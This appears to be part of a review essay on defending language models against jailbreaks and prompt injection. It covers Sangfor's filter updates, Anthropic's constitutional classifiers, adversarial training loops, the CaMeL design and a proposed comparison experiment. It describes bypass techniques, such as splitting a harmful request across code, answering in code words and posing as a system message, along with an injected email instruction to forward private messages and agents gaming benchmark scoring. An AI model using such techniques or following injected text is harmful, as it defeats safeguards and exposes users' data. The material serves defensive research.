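### Fast fixes in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, on a filter in daily use. It describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the filter it sells to other businesses. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so the company has an interest in the results.

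When a new threat gets past the filter, staff confirm it and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless half includes text in the same style or on the same subject as the harmful examples, so that the filter doesn't learn to block every role-play or mention of gambling. The system keeps every example that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and retrains the filter on these and the material from earlier rounds.

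One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, meaning that the filter reached an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and lost no more than five points on any earlier one. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

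The updates didn't make the filter stricter overall. The role-play update cut the share of harmless role-play requests that the filter wrongly blocked from 67% to under 2%. Scores on six general benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly over the six rounds that Ming and colleagues studied in detail.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a quicker update, in which the filter adds attacks it missed to a store of examples. Its average detection rate reached 80% after only 90 attack prompts, which is useful progress but still leaves one attack in five undetected.

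### How little one fix helps with the next threat

Sangfor's results also show the main weakness of instance fixes. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the filter on all six threats, including those that version hadn't trained on yet. The table lists the F1 scores in the order the threats arrived.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
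| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For each of the last five threats, all the earlier updates together raised the score by an average of about 7 points, and the threat's own update raised it by about 36. Some of these threats are new subjects, and training on gambling would not be expected to help with mathematical symbols. But classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols are all ways of disguising a harmful request, and the filter learned the particular disguises but very little about disguise in general. The classical Chinese update changed the score on mathematical symbols by −0.6 points, and the role-play update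 changed it by +2.1.

Developers can't start fixing a weakness until someone notices the attack. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, a filter that updates itself when an input looks unusual. Two kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never detected them and never adapted. Sangfor learned about such gaps mainly from customers.

These tests used samples of real traffic, so they don't show what happens when an attacker studies the repaired filter and tries again. Two studies of ordinary software suggest what might happen. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) looked for flaws that let an AI agent get a high score on a benchmark without doing the work. Patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when the researchers searched again, only four patches had cut the success rate by more than half. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers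 or Defenders?* (2026), an AI attacker kept attacking a program while an AI defender repaired it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, and in one case it read the repair and bypassed it. Program flaws differ from weaknesses in a language model, so these numbers don't apply to language models, but Google found a similar gap between replayed and new attacks when it tested Gemini 2.5.

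*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses game theory to study a defender who commits to a level of testing and repair before the attacker decides how hard to search. It separates three requirements: testing must keep finding attacks that still work, the developer must repair what testing finds, and later updates must preserve earlier repairs. Sangfor's system repairs weaknesses and preserves those repairs well, but it relies on staff and outsiders to find the next disguised attack.

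Repairs can also damage behaviour that was fine before. *PatchBench* (2026) provides confirmed jailbreaks for measuring this damage when developers repair a model by editing its internal activations. Each jailbreak comes with one behaviour to remove and a set of similar prompts for checking side effects.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Repeated attacks can lead developers to change a system's design. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that read what goes into and comes out of the model. The filters train on artificial examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous subject such as chemical weapons. According to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation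 cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when further testing found two ways past these filters. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material, such as a long piece of code, and has the model put it back together. The other has the model answer in a private code, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. The answer looked harmless because the output filter checked it without the request.

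Anthropic replaced its two filters with one that evaluates the answer together with the request, rather than training the output filter on lists of code words. This makes many private codes easier to recognise, including ones that no tester has tried. Later versions needed less computation because a simple classifier screened all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the simple classifier is a probe that uses the protected model's activations.

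Human testers attacked each system with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
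| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The protected model, the questions and the prizes also changed between tests. All three newer systems had lower rates than the first, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is hard to judge.

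The paper also shows why a developer needs more than one group of attackers. Nobody in Anthropic's paid testing programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Attackers who get past a filter may still get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

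Anthropic's work is partly a process-level defence, since the company attacked each new design and used the first results to change what the filter reads. But people still ran most of this testing and redesign. Cunningham and colleagues list automated red-teaming as a possible future source of training data.

### The case for process-level defences

Fixing a single weakness leaves attackers free to look for another. Developers can also change how they build and test models so that they find new attacks before attackers do, and controlled comparisons suggest that this helps. OpenAI found that a defender was more robust when trained against an attacker that kept learning than against attackers that did not. Similarly, He and colleagues got a more robust defender by training on discovered attacks instead of ready-made templates.

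In OpenAI's training runs, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then fell, as the defender learned to resist the current strategy and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attacks, such as text posing as a new system message, appeared early, and fake reasoning and other complex attacks appeared only later. A developer who stopped once the model resisted all the early attacks would never have seen the later ones.

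The main objection is the amount of computation and work required. Sangfor's filter needs about six hours on eight graphics processors for each new threat, plus the work of writing the examples. That processor time is tiny compared with what OpenAI used to train GPT-Red. Adversarial training is also awkward on a small scale. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) ran four to seven rounds, depending on the model and the available computing power, each with a new gradient search on 200 examples. The researchers had to train the largest model more gently to stop its accuracy on ordinary inputs from collapsing.

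Extra rounds of revision may also help little. *EvoDefense* (2026) repeatedly revised a defence for several small models. On one Qwen model, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 8.1% after one round to 2.8% after two. By the fifth round, the success rate of another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, had risen from 4.4% to 6.6%. The rise may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect every extra round to improve the defence.

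A defender can also become good at resisting only one attacker, and using several reduces this risk. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacker models produced 25 successes against Claude Opus 4.6 (15 from the best single attacker), 30 against GPT-5.4 (16 from the best) and 53 against Gemini 2.5 Pro (24 from the best). The three attackers together made three times as many runs as one, so some of the extra successes came from more attempts rather than different methods.

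Training does not guarantee that a model will resist attacks nobody found, however many attackers the developer uses. Red-teamers can repeat a few strategies in thousands of wordings, and even a varied search covers only the places where the developer lets it put text. A process-level defence therefore makes a malicious email less likely to work, but does not limit what happens if it does.

### CaMeL and the limits of a fooled model

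CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits the damage from manipulated inputs by using separate models to plan and to read untrusted content. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a simple programming language. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot call any tools.

For the inbox summary, the plan might fetch the unread emails, pass each one to the quarantined model for a short summary, and show the results to the user. The quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction to forward private messages. Even if it is completely fooled, it can only return text for the summary, and no step in the plan sends an email.

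He et al. compared their training method, PIPETTE, with CaMeL on the AgentDojo tasks. They averaged the attack success rate and utility under attack over five static attacks.

| Model | Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| | CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.48% | 33.05% | 40.21% |
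| | CaMeL | 1.33% | 27.95% | 41.24% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 39.05% | 41.24% |

On Qwen3-4B, both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, but under attack the agent with CaMeL completed far fewer of the users' tasks, fewer even than the undefended agent. He and colleagues explain that CaMeL can block legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a manager's latest email requires, the privileged model can't write the full plan before the email has been read. With no attack, the loss was much smaller, at four of 97 tasks on Qwen and none on Llama.

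The ASRs probably overstate how well PIPETTE would do relative to CaMeL against a determined attacker. All five attacks were static, and PIPETTE's ASR reached 10% on one model under a genetic search. CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, because no text in an email can add a step to a plan that is already fixed. He and colleagues didn't run an adaptive search against CaMeL, so its ASR under one is unknown.

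The guarantee is also narrow. According to He and colleagues, CaMeL prevents an injection from calling unauthorised tools when the plan is fixed in advance. The summary can still be false, because an email can contain a lie that the quarantined model repeats. An attacker might also supply a false value for a step already in the plan, such as the amount of a payment, which may be how some of the remaining 1.71% succeeded. The design relies on the user's request being trustworthy, but in Cline's set-up a privileged model would have planned from the attacker's issue title.

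CaMeL therefore suits tasks with predictable steps and expensive mistakes, such as payments. An agent that must choose its next step based on what it has just read needs a model that can itself resist injections. A developer can also put a model trained on attacks inside a restricted system, much as Google combined such training with a warning in its tests of Gemini.

### Whether the process causes the improvement

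The claim that changing how models are built and tested protects them better than fixing single weaknesses is about cause and effect. Testing it requires applying both approaches to the same starting model, spending the same amount on each, and comparing the results. No published study appears to have done this.

Each existing comparison leaves something out. OpenAI's results for successive GPT-5 models don't isolate the effect of training on attacks. Its experiment with learning and frozen attackers didn't hold computation equal, and even the frozen attackers wrote new attacks throughout. He and colleagues compared discovered attacks with templates, but finding attacks takes more work than copying templates. Ming and colleagues compared their fast fixes with slower manual fixes and with AdaptiveGuard, so they never tested a model trained in a loop.

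The benchmark study is the closest to a full comparison, although it concerns software. After single patches mostly failed to stop renewed attacks, the researchers repeated the cycle of patching and attacking up to three times on four benchmarks, which removed most of the remaining flaws. But they chose these four because a single patch had already worked well on them, and the four shared features such as strong isolation between the agent and the scoring. The result suggests that repeated testing works when the design is sound, but it can't show whether it would also work on a poor design.

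### A fair comparison

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) provides a useful template. It starts three training runs from the same models, with the same random seed and the same 96 harmful requests. In one run the defender learns along with the attacker, in another the defender stays frozen, and in the third both learn but the attacker learns at half speed. Differences between the runs are therefore easier to attribute to the change that the researcher made. The missing experiment needs the same kind of control, with one model patched attack by attack and another trained in a loop:

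1. Make two copies of one base model and give each the same budget for every round.
2. At the start of a round, give both copies the same newly reported attacks. The patched copy spends its whole budget on variants of these attacks and on training against them. The other copy also trains on them, but spends part of its budget searching for further attacks on its current version.
3. Test both copies with attackers that had no part in the training, and give each attacker the same number of queries against each copy.
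4. Pool the attacks that succeeded on either copy, use them as the reports for the next round, and bring in new attackers for the next test.
5. Repeat for several rounds, and run the whole experiment several times with different random seeds.

The budget has to include the search for attacks as well as the training, since the search may be the most expensive part. It should also include people's time:

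$$B=C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{variants}}+C_{\text{training}}+wH$$

The *C* terms are computing costs in money, *H* is the number of hours people work, and *w* is the cost per hour. For the patched copy, *C*<sub>search</sub> is zero.

The main result after round *r* would be the difference between the two copies when each faces its most successful attacker:

$$\Delta_r=\max_{a}\text{ASR}_a(P_r)-\max_{a}\text{ASR}_a(L_r)$$

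where *P<sub>r</sub>* is the patched copy, *L<sub>r</sub>* is the copy trained in a loop, and *a* ranges over the fresh attackers. A positive value favours the loop. The attackers should include people, an automated search that rewrites ordinary text, and an attacker model trained from scratch against each finished copy. The researchers would also have to report benign utility and utility under attack.

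To detect a fall in attack success rate from 20% to 10% with 80% reliability, the test needs about 200 independent scenarios per copy, far more than the 40 tasks that He and colleagues used for their adaptive attacks. Running both copies on the same scenarios would probably reduce the number needed somewhat.

The researchers should measure speed separately, since it is the main advantage of fixing single weaknesses. They could record how many hours each reported attack keeps working and multiply by the number of people it would reach in that time. The patched copy might do better on this measure even if the other copy resists new attacks better. They could also test each copy with and without CaMeL to see whether the choice of training still matters when a fooled model can do little damage.

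If instance fixes protect only against the attacks they copy, the patched copy should resist old attacks in every round, while fresh attackers should keep succeeding about as often as before. If the search is worth the effort, Δ should grow from round to round. The answer may also depend on the search budget, because a small search may find nothing that isn't already in the reports. The experiment should therefore include at least one small budget and one large one.
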